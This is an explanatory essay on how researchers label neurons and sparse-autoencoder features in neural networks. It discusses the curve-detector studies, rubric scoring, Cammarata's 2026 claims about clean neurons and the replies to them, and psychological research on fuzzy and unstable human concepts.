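# Human Judgement, Fuzzy Concepts and Hand-Made Labels in Neural Network Interpretability

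## What it means to label part of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Nobody writes down what its internal parts are for, and the field of interpretability tries to find out. In one of its most common methods, a researcher picks one small part of a network, looks by eye at the inputs that activate it most, and names the part after what they have in common, such as "curve detector". Researchers tend to call a part interpretable if it is easy to name.

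It is less clear what this judgement establishes. The label names a human concept, but many such concepts have vague boundaries, and different people apply them differently. Critics question whether researchers can learn anything about the network from such a judgement. At a minimum, they have learned that a person could find a common property in a small, selected set of inputs. Whether they have learned more depends on what they mean by the label and which further tests it would pass.

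### The basic terms

A *neuron* is a single unit of a network. For each input, it outputs one number, called its *activation*. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the name curve detectors to some neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Each curve detector has a high activation for curved lines at one orientation and a low activation for straight lines or sharp corners. In a language model, each input is a token (a word or piece of a word) in its context, so a neuron has an activation at every token of a text.

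Many neurons are hard to name because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it detects some subtle trait shared by cats and cars, because images generated to activate the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons.

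If that is right, single neurons are the wrong thing to label, and much current work looks at features instead. A *feature* is a direction in a network's activations, or a weighted combination of neurons, that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature for Arabic script in a small language model. At least 27 of the layer's 512 neurons contributed noticeably to it. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the twenty examples that activated it most, and it had just one such example, so anyone inspecting the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that "feature" has no agreed definition, and researchers use the word for several different ideas.

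The usual tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations that the first network produces on some input, the rewriting has the form

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is that feature's activation on the input, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the rewriting and the total size of the feature activations, and the penalty on size pushes most of the activations to zero. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the company Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active at any one token. One of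 them responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The autoencoder itself supplies no such description. It returns numbered directions, and someone has to work out what number 31,164,353 is about.

The word *component* covers neurons and features. A *label* is a word or phrase that someone attaches to a component to describe what it responds to or does.

### From activations to a phrase

To label a component, a researcher first runs a large and varied collection of inputs through the network and records the component's activation on each. The choice of inputs determines which components can be labelled. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used ten million tokens of text, yet about 15% of the features in one large dictionary never activated. With a collection closer to the autoencoder's training text, that share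 fell to 1%.

The researcher picks inputs to look at from this record, traditionally the ten or twenty with the highest activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning at the top of their range and show their mixed responses only lower down. They therefore divided the range between zero and the maximum into eleven equal intervals and sampled from each. When Paulo and colleagues used only the top examples, they got concise, specific labels that missed much of what the feature responded to. But examples spread evenly over the range sometimes led to labels too broad to be informative.

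The next step is to colour each part of the input by how strongly the component activates there. Templeton and colleagues shade each token from white, for no activation, to orange, for the strongest. Without the shading, a reader of a paragraph about a holiday in San Francisco could not tell whether the component was responding to the bridge, the city or the holiday. Images need more work because a neuron gives only one number for a whole patch of a picture. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a curve neuron and found that many of the pictures that activated it most strongly showed clocks. They could rule out "clocks" as the label only by tracing which parts of each picture had caused the activation.

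Then somebody looks for what the coloured passages share and writes it down. The shared property can be almost anything, such as a topic, a turn of phrase or even the length of the sentences. In an illustration from Paulo and colleagues, the passages contain phrases such as "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". Another labeller might have written the shorter, narrower "going back". Both labels fit the passages, and the procedure so far gives no reason to prefer either.

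A language model wrote that label. Language models now write most labels, following the same steps, because nobody can read examples for millions of features by hand. Paulo and colleagues showed their labelling model forty snippets per feature, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. A newer pipeline, in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), puts angled brackets round any word whose activation exceeds a tenth of the feature's maximum and asks for a description of at most twenty words. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models each wrote one-sentence descriptions and then tested the other's. These procedures still involve judgement, because the model settles on one phrase after reading a few dozen examples. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*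 (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that the result depends heavily on the wording of the request and on which model writes it.

### Three claims behind one label

Someone who labels a component "Arabic script" may be claiming that it responds to Arabic script, that it responds to nothing else, or that the network uses it as a representation of Arabic script. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

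Bricken and colleagues use *sensitivity* to mean that a feature is usually active when the concept is present. Their Arabic feature does fairly well. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with a score for how likely the text was to be in Arabic script. But in a random sample it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

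This test is easy for Arabic script, because a program can recognise the letters. For more abstract concepts, somebody has to find or write texts that contain the concept without biasing the result through their choice of texts, and Templeton and colleagues admit that they had trouble doing this rigorously. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was more active than any other feature on every version.

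Other features generalize less well across languages and scripts. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian and selected features in Google's Gemma 3 model that had labels about content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to activate on the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in a rewording of the English. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often in Serbian's Cyrillic script as in its Latin script, although the two versions matched letter for letter. Nothing in the labels indicated either gap. The fourfold figure is an upper bound because Karne chose features that were active on English and Russian, but that choice cannot explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts.

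The claim that a component responds only to what its label describes is called *specificity* or, in *Curve Detectors*, purity. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic script feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is highly active. The bridge feature is similar. Its strong activations are almost entirely on the bridge, and its weak ones are on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues leave open what the weak activations mean. The feature may respond strongly to central cases and weakly to related ones, the autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong. Only the last would be a fault in the label, but a list of examples is not enough to distinguish the three.

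Neither sensitivity nor specificity shows that the network uses the component. A sparse autoencoder learns from activations alone, so a feature could reflect a regularity in the text that doesn't affect the network's output. Templeton and colleagues first saw one feature respond to a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. It responded to the same misspelling in two other programming languages but not in ordinary English prose, and it also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. They settled on errors in code as the concept, but noted that this evidence showed only what activates the feature. To test its effect on the output, they changed its activation. On correct code, forcing the activation to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message. On faulty code, forcing it far below zero made the model give the output that the code would have produced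 without the bug.

A component can also have a clear effect but no clear trigger. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description covers the inputs that activate it. Someone following the usual procedure of looking only at those inputs would probably have called the feature uninterpretable.

### Convincing labels and true ones

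A label can convince everyone who sees the examples and still be wrong about the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated the neuron were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described events and opened with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

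Any one of these sets would have supported a confident label. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Part of their explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore often look alike, even when the direction doesn't encode what they share. The label "questions about songs" fairly described the Quora sentences but not the neuron, and nobody could have discovered the error by studying those sentences more carefully.

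Sharkey and colleagues make the same distinction between faithful explanations, which are true of what the network does, and those that are merely plausible to a reader. They complain that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and warn that people may project familiar concepts onto a network that works with unfamiliar ones. Yet the field has had no obvious substitute for human judgement. Bricken and colleagues also scored components automatically, but wrote that "we do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment". They had one member of the team rate features and neurons without knowing which was which, which keeps the rater from favouring features but doesn't guard against a false label that any rater would find convincing.

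Researchers can test whether a convincing label is true in several ways. They can have different people judge the same component, or have one person judge it twice, to see how much the judgements vary. They can ask someone to predict the component's activations on new inputs from the label alone. They can repeat the labelling procedure on networks with random weights to learn how often people find concepts in networks that were never trained. They can describe one component by several methods and check whether the descriptions agree. They can also remove a component's activation (*ablation*), or raise and lower it (*steering*), to test whether the network's output changes as the label implies.

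## Three cases of labelling and colouring by hand

Somebody has to make a judgement before any of these tests can begin, and researchers have done this in quite different ways. In 2020 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, sorted several hundred pictures into four groups to test how well one neuron detected curves. In 2023 a researcher at Anthropic scored neurons and features out of 14. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the start-up Goodfire, estimated how many separate functions a neuron in a large language model usually has, and other researchers still disagree about the answer.

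### Sorting pictures of curves

In 2020, Cammarata and five colleagues studied neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, one of ten curve detectors in that layer. They already had evidence that it responded to curves. For example, every image they generated to activate it strongly contained a curve. They wanted to know how closely its activation on ordinary photographs followed a person's judgement.

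A plain random sample would have told them little. The neuron is active on only about 11% of image patches and strongly active on very few, so several hundred random patches might not have included one clear case. Instead they divided the range of activation into steps of 100 units and drew the same number of patches at random from each step. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups:

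- *Curve*: the patch has a curve in roughly the orientation that the neuron prefers, and the curve crosses most of the patch.
- *Imperfect curve*: the patch has a similar curve with at least one significant defect. It may be too flat or slightly off in its orientation, or an angle may interrupt it.
- *Unrelated*: the patch has no curve.
- *Opposing curve*: the patch has a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

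Only the last definition contains a number. Cammarata had to decide by eye what was too flat, and how far a curve could turn before it was more than slightly off. The definitions also depend on the neuron. "Opposing curve" makes sense as a group mainly because such curves give this neuron its most negative values, before the network replaces negative values with zero. So Cammarata labelled without seeing the activations, but knew exactly what the neuron was supposed to detect.

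The researchers plotted the result as a stack of coloured bands. Activation increases from left to right, and the height of each band shows the share of patches at that activation that Cammarata put in one group. The bands separated cleanly, and the neuron was highly selective for curves when it was strongly active. The colours show decisions that Cammarata made before anyone compared them with the activations, whereas in most displays colour shows the activation, and the labeller sees it before thinking of a label.

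Agreement was worse when the neuron's activation was weak. The neuron was active on many patches in which Cammarata had seen no proper curve. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was in the patch or was an illusion. The researchers traced what had caused the activation in these patches and found subtle curves in many of them. They suggested that in such cases the neuron detected curves better than a person could.

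That may be right, but the second look is weaker evidence than the blind sorting, because anyone taking it knew that the neuron had responded and was looking for a curve. A tired judge would also have missed faint curves in the patches that the neuron ignored. If every disagreement between the judge and the neuron counts as the judge's mistake, sorting by hand can never show that the label is wrong.

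Researchers often summarise a comparison like this with a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of patches activating the neuron that contain a curve, and recall is the share of patches containing a curve that activate the neuron. The 2020 study omitted this because the neuron is inactive on most patches, and even a low rate of labelling error among those would make the measured recall far too low. Suppose one patch in 10,000 contains a curve and the neuron responds to that patch alone. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of the others, about 101 patches will be labelled as curves, and a perfect detector will appear to have a recall of about 1%. In the study, once the researchers allowed for how common each level of activation was, most of the patches labelled as curves seemed to be ones that activated the neuron weakly or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to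 labelling error and the rarity of curves.

They therefore asked how much each group contributes to the neuron's average activation. If p(x) is how common an activation of x is, and s(x) is the share of patches at that activation that went into the first two groups, then the contribution of curves and imperfect curves is

Σ x·p(x)·s(x) / Σ x·p(x)

with both sums running over all activations. An inactive patch counts for nothing, and a patch with an activation of 400 counts four times as much as one with an activation of 100. By this measure curves and imperfect curves made up 55%.

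It isn't obvious whether 55% is a good result. The researchers thought the remaining patches were labelling errors or noisy pictures that had activated the neuron by accident, but a sceptic could conclude that the neuron also responds to something else. The figure also depends heavily on the weighting, since curves dominate among the strongest activations and nearly vanish if every patch counts equally. The hand labels alone can't settle what the neuron responds to, and the researchers relied on further experiments, such as drawing artificial curves and angles.

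Neuron 406 in the next layer was difficult to label for a different reason. It looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responded confusingly to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. "Tilted circle" covers all three angles, so the neuron now seemed to detect one thing instead of several. The researchers gave it as an example of how subjective interpretability can be. At some depth the network moves from shapes to objects, and in between a person has to choose whether to label a neuron as detecting a shape or an object.

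### Marks out of 14

Unlike Cammarata, who knew what to look for, Bricken and colleagues had no hypothesis in advance about most of the features and neurons they compared in a small language model. A blinded rater had to propose an interpretation for each component and then score it on four things: confidence in the interpretation, how consistently the examples fitted it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the words that the component made the model more likely to produce next. The median total was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

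The marks for specificity discourage a rater from choosing an interpretation so broad that anything would fit. The marks for confidence describe how sure the rater is. Anyone who saw only Quora sentences could have given high marks for confidence, consistency and specificity to the BERT neuron whose top Quora sentences were all about the meaning of songs. Of the four criteria, only the one about the model's next words uses evidence beyond the examples that suggested the interpretation.

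A score of 0 is harder to understand than a score of 12. One neuron in the same model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. A person can easily recognise each of these, but no obvious interpretation covers them all. Under a rubric that requires a single interpretation, such a neuron may therefore get the same low score as one with no discernible pattern.

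The rater may also be right that there is no single concept to find. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron that can only be on or off. The network receives four kinds of input, A, B, C and D, equally often, and each kind has its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly for A but has to guess among three tokens for everything else. Its average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, even though A and B are unrelated. Training can therefore favour a neuron that groups unrelated things.

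### The neuron for cats and cars

By 2026 Cammarata had come to believe that many verdicts of this kind were mistakes. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata calls informal and a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for neurons with unrelated jobs, including some that Cammarata had helped to publish. One famous example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, had concluded that it did not detect any trait that the two share. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape found in both.

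Two changes of method led to the new label, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an October 2026 article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). Researchers had generated the older images by altering a picture until the neuron's activation was as high as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so this procedure tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not this neuron responded to them. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure so that its images activated the neuron in much the same way as real photographs. They also looked at what pushes the neuron's value furthest below zero. Foxes' faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat gave the highest values, and balls, wheels and round faces gave the lowest.

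The new label has the advantage of covering flames and jets of water, which nobody would have expected from "cat faces and car fronts". It can also be tested by experiment. If it is right, a plain drawing of a V, with no fur or metal, should activate the neuron strongly, and a cat's face with a round outline shouldn't. But V shapes are easy to find in photographs once somebody is looking for them, and the label has to account for the cat legs as well. The blind sorting that Cammarata did for curves in 2020 would be a good test, with a judge marking V shapes in pictures from every level of activation.

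Cammarata similarly revised the explanation of the circuit that first led the field to talk about superposition. A car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread its signal over a group of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. In the new account, as 雷峰网 describes it, the supposed dog neurons detect left-right symmetrical things facing the camera, including many cars and dogs.

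Cammarata's general explanation for why one neuron responds to such different things is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron begins to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 雷峰网 gives a longer chain as an illustration, in which a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and finally to broccoli.

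Each step in that chain is reasonable, but the two ends may not belong to one concept, because a long enough chain of small resemblances can connect almost any two things. Researchers can test this explanation, because it implies that the intermediate steps appeared in order during training. Superposition does not imply this, because on that view the network puts things together only because they rarely interfere with each other. If researchers find that the chain did grow during training, then the neuron's responses have a common history, but a person still has to decide whether that is enough to give them the same label.

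The size of the network also affects what one neuron covers. 雷峰网 describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1, which contains the ten curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. Each of the ten new neurons was interpretable and covered a broader range of features, which would be surprising if networks respond to a shortage of neurons by mixing unrelated things. One neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten that had each preferred a different orientation. Both "curve at this orientation" and "curve at any orientation" look like single concepts, yet they would lead to opposite labels for some pictures. In the 2020 sorting, an opposing curve counted against the label, but for the new neuron it would count in favour.

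### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata's figures for language models are counts of *poles*. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Neurons in many recent language models multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and different inputs may cause each. The neuron for V shapes has Vs at its positive pole and round things at its negative pole.

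In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. The share of whole neurons with one main job at each pole must be lower, about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if a neuron's two poles are independent.

Cammarata contrasts these figures with the median of 0 out of 14 from 2023, and with an automated OpenAI project that year that could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the change. But the rubric scored a single interpretation, whereas the audits count jobs and allow each job offshoots, and the earlier model had just one layer with 512 neurons. We can't tell from these numbers alone how much of the improvement comes from the networks, the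 tools or the way of counting.

Cammarata says in a note that the 90% figure depends on several choices, starting with how far down into the weak activations to look. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A judge who includes the weak activations will find more related things on each neuron, but in Cammarata's experience this seldom makes a legible neuron illegible. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, which is a looser standard than having one main job.

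Judges may also differ on which activations count as strong. One might take the top few per cent of a neuron's activations, and another everything above some fraction of its maximum. These rules can pick out quite different inputs for a neuron that is very rarely active. Cammarata is wary of applying any one rule to all neurons and prefers to trust the range that each neuron has learned, which makes it harder for others to repeat the count.

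The tool can also mislead the judge. The *Titanic* neuron appeared to have several unrelated jobs until somebody noticed that the next word in those passages was often "boat". The tool used only the text before each token, so it could not reveal this pattern. Cammarata writes that apparently unrelated jobs almost always turn out to have an explanation of this kind. A quick look at coloured text is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. The opposite verdict also calls for caution, because a judge who expects every stray response to make sense will keep looking until they find an explanation.

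Finally, the count depends on what the judge regards as "one thing". Two closely related idioms in different languages could count as one thing or two. Cammarata doesn't think much in interpretability depends on this, and cares more about why things share a neuron than how many there are. He kept the overall figure partly because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. His answer is fair if the question is whether neurons are worth studying at all, but anyone comparing the 90% with a figure for another model would need to know that both judges had divided things up in the same way.

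### Counting by what the network does

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to rely less on whether texts look alike. The paper is the technical companion to the essay, and Cammarata is one of its five authors. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another model in the same family. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. They then group the neuron's activations by similar connections and call each group a mode. AI agents run experiments on the neuron and write a short description of it. Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode whose effects far outweighed the rest.

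This changes what the judge has to compare, because two passages that seem unrelated to a reader belong to one mode if the network handles them in much the same way. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on "what constitutes a single concept", and that some neurons really are polysemantic. Their method still needs a threshold. Somebody has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to form one mode, just as Cammarata had to decide how flat a curve could be.

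Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example of how much the interpretation of a neuron can change when researchers look at what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, is active for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely in the output. A labeller who saw only the two questions might well call the neuron polysemantic, and an automated description of when it activates didn't mention the name.

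In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This supports Cammarata's general view, but it measures something different from the 90% figure. If a neuron added one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, it would never add two at once, but a judge could still count two functions.

### Replies to the essay

The essay drew much attention, but several established researchers were unconvinced. *MIT Technology Review* collected some of their responses, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay would give outsiders unrealistic ideas about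 the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because someone who knew what every neuron responded to would still have to work out how thousands of neurons act together to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts part of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

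Researchers can measure how many neurons a reader would have to follow. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of their model they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and measured what share of the neurons each had to keep. Within every family of ordinary models, in which all the neurons are available for every token, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number to keep still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if nearly every neuron in a large model has a good label, explaining a single token means reading more labels than in a small model.

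Another reply is about the texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work and then returns to the reasons for doing interpretability. One is to anticipate the unexpected ways models can behave in situations unlike their training data. A label drawn from ordinary text may not hold in those situations. The labels for the BERT neuron changed with the collection of text, and a count of one job per pole could change in the same way.

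### What the judge had to decide

These researchers all had to decide how much weak activations should matter. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues weighted each patch by its activation. Bricken and colleagues sampled from equal intervals, so the rater saw weak activations as well as strong ones. By 2026 Cammarata preferred to follow each neuron's natural range. None of these choices is unreasonable, but a neuron whose response is clear at the top of its range and vague lower down will look better or worse depending on which one a researcher makes.

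The judge's part in choosing the concept also grew. In 2020 Cammarata wrote down four definitions and applied them to 800 patches, so another person could apply the same definitions to the same patches and check how often they agreed with Cammarata. The rater in 2023 chose the concept and then marked how well it fitted. In the audits of 2026, the number of jobs counted depends on where the judge separates one concept from the next. Blinding helps in the first two cases because it prevents the judge from favouring a result, but it doesn't help the judge decide whether a steam engine is part of the same concept as the *Titanic*.

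## Fuzzy and unstable concepts, and the argument against human judgement

A judge may be unsure whether a steam engine belongs with the *Titanic* for several reasons. The concept may have no clear boundary. Its members may have no single property in common, or it may be unclear how finely to divide them. The judge's standards may also have changed since the previous neuron. These problems have different remedies, and some harm a label much more than others, though critics of hand-made labels tend to call them all fuzziness.

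### Four separate troubles

Many concepts have blurred boundaries. A semicircle is clearly a curve and the edge of a ruler clearly isn't, but a slightly bent line is a borderline case. In 1965 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed a way to describe such cases mathematically. An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't, whereas a *fuzzy set* gives each thing x a degree of membership μ(x), which can be any number from 0 to 1. The semicircle might be a curve to degree 1, the ruler's edge to degree 0 and the bent line to degree 0.4. In Zadeh's system the degree to which something is not a curve is 1 − μ(x), so the bent line is also a non-curve to degree 0.6.

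A degree of membership is different from a probability. If someone estimates a 40% chance that a covered drawing shows a semicircle, lifting the cover will settle the question. But a judge could measure a bent line as precisely as they like and still not know whether to call it a curve. So when a rater gives a neuron 0.7 for "curve detector", a reader needs to know whether the rater is 70% sure that it detects curves, or quite sure that it detects them moderately well.

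Other concepts group things by *family resemblance*, an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used games as his example. Some games have no winner, some depend only on luck, and a child bouncing a ball against a wall has no opponent. Each game resembles some of the others, but no property seems to be common to all of them. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) argued that the most typical members of a category share many features with its other members and few with members of neighbouring categories.

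Concepts based on family resemblance often have blurred boundaries, but they can have sharp ones. Suppose a club counts anything as a game if it has at least three of five listed properties. Two games might share only one property, and no property need be common to all of them, yet the boundary is sharp. Tallness, by contrast, depends only on height, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. A labeller who insists on one property common to every example will reject a group of inputs linked only by family resemblance, even when its boundary is sharp.

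Concepts also come at different levels of detail, or *grain*. A neuron that responds to forty kinds of car, including saloons, taxis and hatchbacks, may detect one concept or forty. That question would remain even if everyone agreed on which vehicles are taxis. The choice of grain can greatly change the number of concepts counted. Suppose a network distinguishes red, green and blue circles, triangles and squares. One person could list six concepts (three colours and three shapes) and another nine (one for each coloured shape), and both lists would cover the same nine drawings. With ten colours and ten shapes, the lists would have 20 and 100 entries. Cammarata's count of jobs per pole depends on such a choice.

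Finally, the judge can *drift*. Someone may begin a session by accepting any bend as a curve and, three hundred pictures later, require a proper arc. This can happen even with a sharp concept. A judge might call people tall above 180 centimetres on Monday and above 185 on Friday, using an exact boundary each day. Two judges may also use different boundaries from the start. A concept is *unstable* if its application varies between judges or in one judge over time, and *fuzzy* if it has borderline cases.

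When a concept has a blurred boundary, researchers can record the degree to which it applies. They can also write down the level of detail before they start counting. Drift in a judge's standards is harder to deal with, because the judge usually doesn't notice it.

### Borderline cases in the laboratory

Psychologists were studying these problems with everyday categories decades before anyone labelled a neuron. Noba's online textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts* describes an experiment in which people barely accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and barely excluded sponges. They also barely accepted seaweed as a vegetable and barely excluded tomatoes and gourds. The judgements formed a continuum from clear members to clear non-members, with no obvious break.

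*Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) is the best-known test of whether people also disagree with themselves. Thirty Princeton students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, and later repeated the task. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was. The first group agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their minds. According to *Nature of Categories*, another textbook chapter, people reversed their decisions about borderline items up to 22% of the time.

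These results could mean that people answer more or less at random when an item isn't obvious. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items in 17 categories and found much more order than that. The share of students who accepted an item rose smoothly with its typicality. If t is an item's typicality on a ten-point scale, with a small correction for each category, then the predicted share is

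P = Φ(0.57·t − 2.91)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The formula gives about 12% for an item with a typicality of 3, 48% for a 5, 86% for a 7 and 99% for a 9. People behaved roughly as if they were all using one scale, with cut-offs scattered around 5.1. Typicality alone accounted for some 86% of the variation between items. Most of the easy items are at the two ends of the scale, which helps any such formula, but the correlation between the predicted and actual shares was still 0.85 when Hampton kept only the 324 borderline items.

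So a blurred boundary can be quite predictable. We can predict what proportion of people will say yes about bookends, even if an individual's answer is hard to guess.

People accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often than their typicality predicted, and accepted whales and porpoises as fish less often. Hampton suggests that looking like a fish raises an animal's typicality, but that people give more weight to what the animal really is when they decide whether it is a fish. People don't always put the underlying nature first, however. In an earlier experiment by Hampton, participants read about the offspring of two zebras, which looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet, and only a third said it was really a zebra. Two careful judges can therefore disagree about a picture without either making a mistake, because one goes by appearance and the other by knowledge.

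### Judges who differ from others and from themselves

Lawrence Barsalou drew a more radical conclusion in 1987. He pointed out that the correlations above 0.9 in earlier experiments, which had seemed to show that people agree closely about typicality, compared the averages of whole groups. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reports that when Barsalou compared individuals, the average correlation between two people ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 across twenty groups. When people rated the same items twice, up to a month apart, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of about 0.80, except when the delay was only an hour.

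Both sets of figures can be right. If any two people's ratings have a correlation of r, then the averages of two groups of n people should have a correlation of about

R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

When r = 0.45, R is 0.96 with thirty people in each group but only 0.45 with one, because averaging largely cancels out individual quirks. Labels for neural networks seldom benefit from averaging, since they usually come from one judge. Cammarata sorted the curve pictures alone in 2020, and a single rater gave the marks out of 14 in 2023.

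Barsalou concluded that people have no fixed concepts in long-term memory and assemble them as needed. One of his examples is the category of things to save from a burning house. Children, jewellery, photo albums and pets seem to belong together only once someone mentions the fire. Barsalou also reported that American students judging from an American point of view rated robins and sparrows as highly typical birds, but chose swans and peacocks when asked to judge from a Chinese point of view.

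Scott was not persuaded that concepts are unstable. Most of the changes in people's own ratings concerned items of middling typicality, where someone can easily give a slightly different number on a seven-point or nine-point scale without changing their opinion. People varied less when they ranked items instead of rating them. Someone judging birds from a Chinese point of view may be using a different concept, "bird from a Chinese point of view", while their ordinary concept of a bird stays the same. Scott also pointed out that participants in the usual experiments saw all the items for a category on one page, so they could work out from the list what the experimenter meant by "animal". Scott therefore had 31 people rate items one at a time on a screen, in random order and mixed with items from other categories, and took the results as support for stable concepts.

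Scott's point about lists applies directly to labelling, although neither side was thinking of neural networks. A labeller sees the top examples together and looks for a concept that fits them, so the examples help create the concept they are supposed to support. The burning house example illustrates the opposite mistake. Someone who saw only the list of children, jewellery and pets would probably think the items were unrelated. A labeller can likewise call a component polysemantic because the purpose that unites its inputs isn't visible in them.

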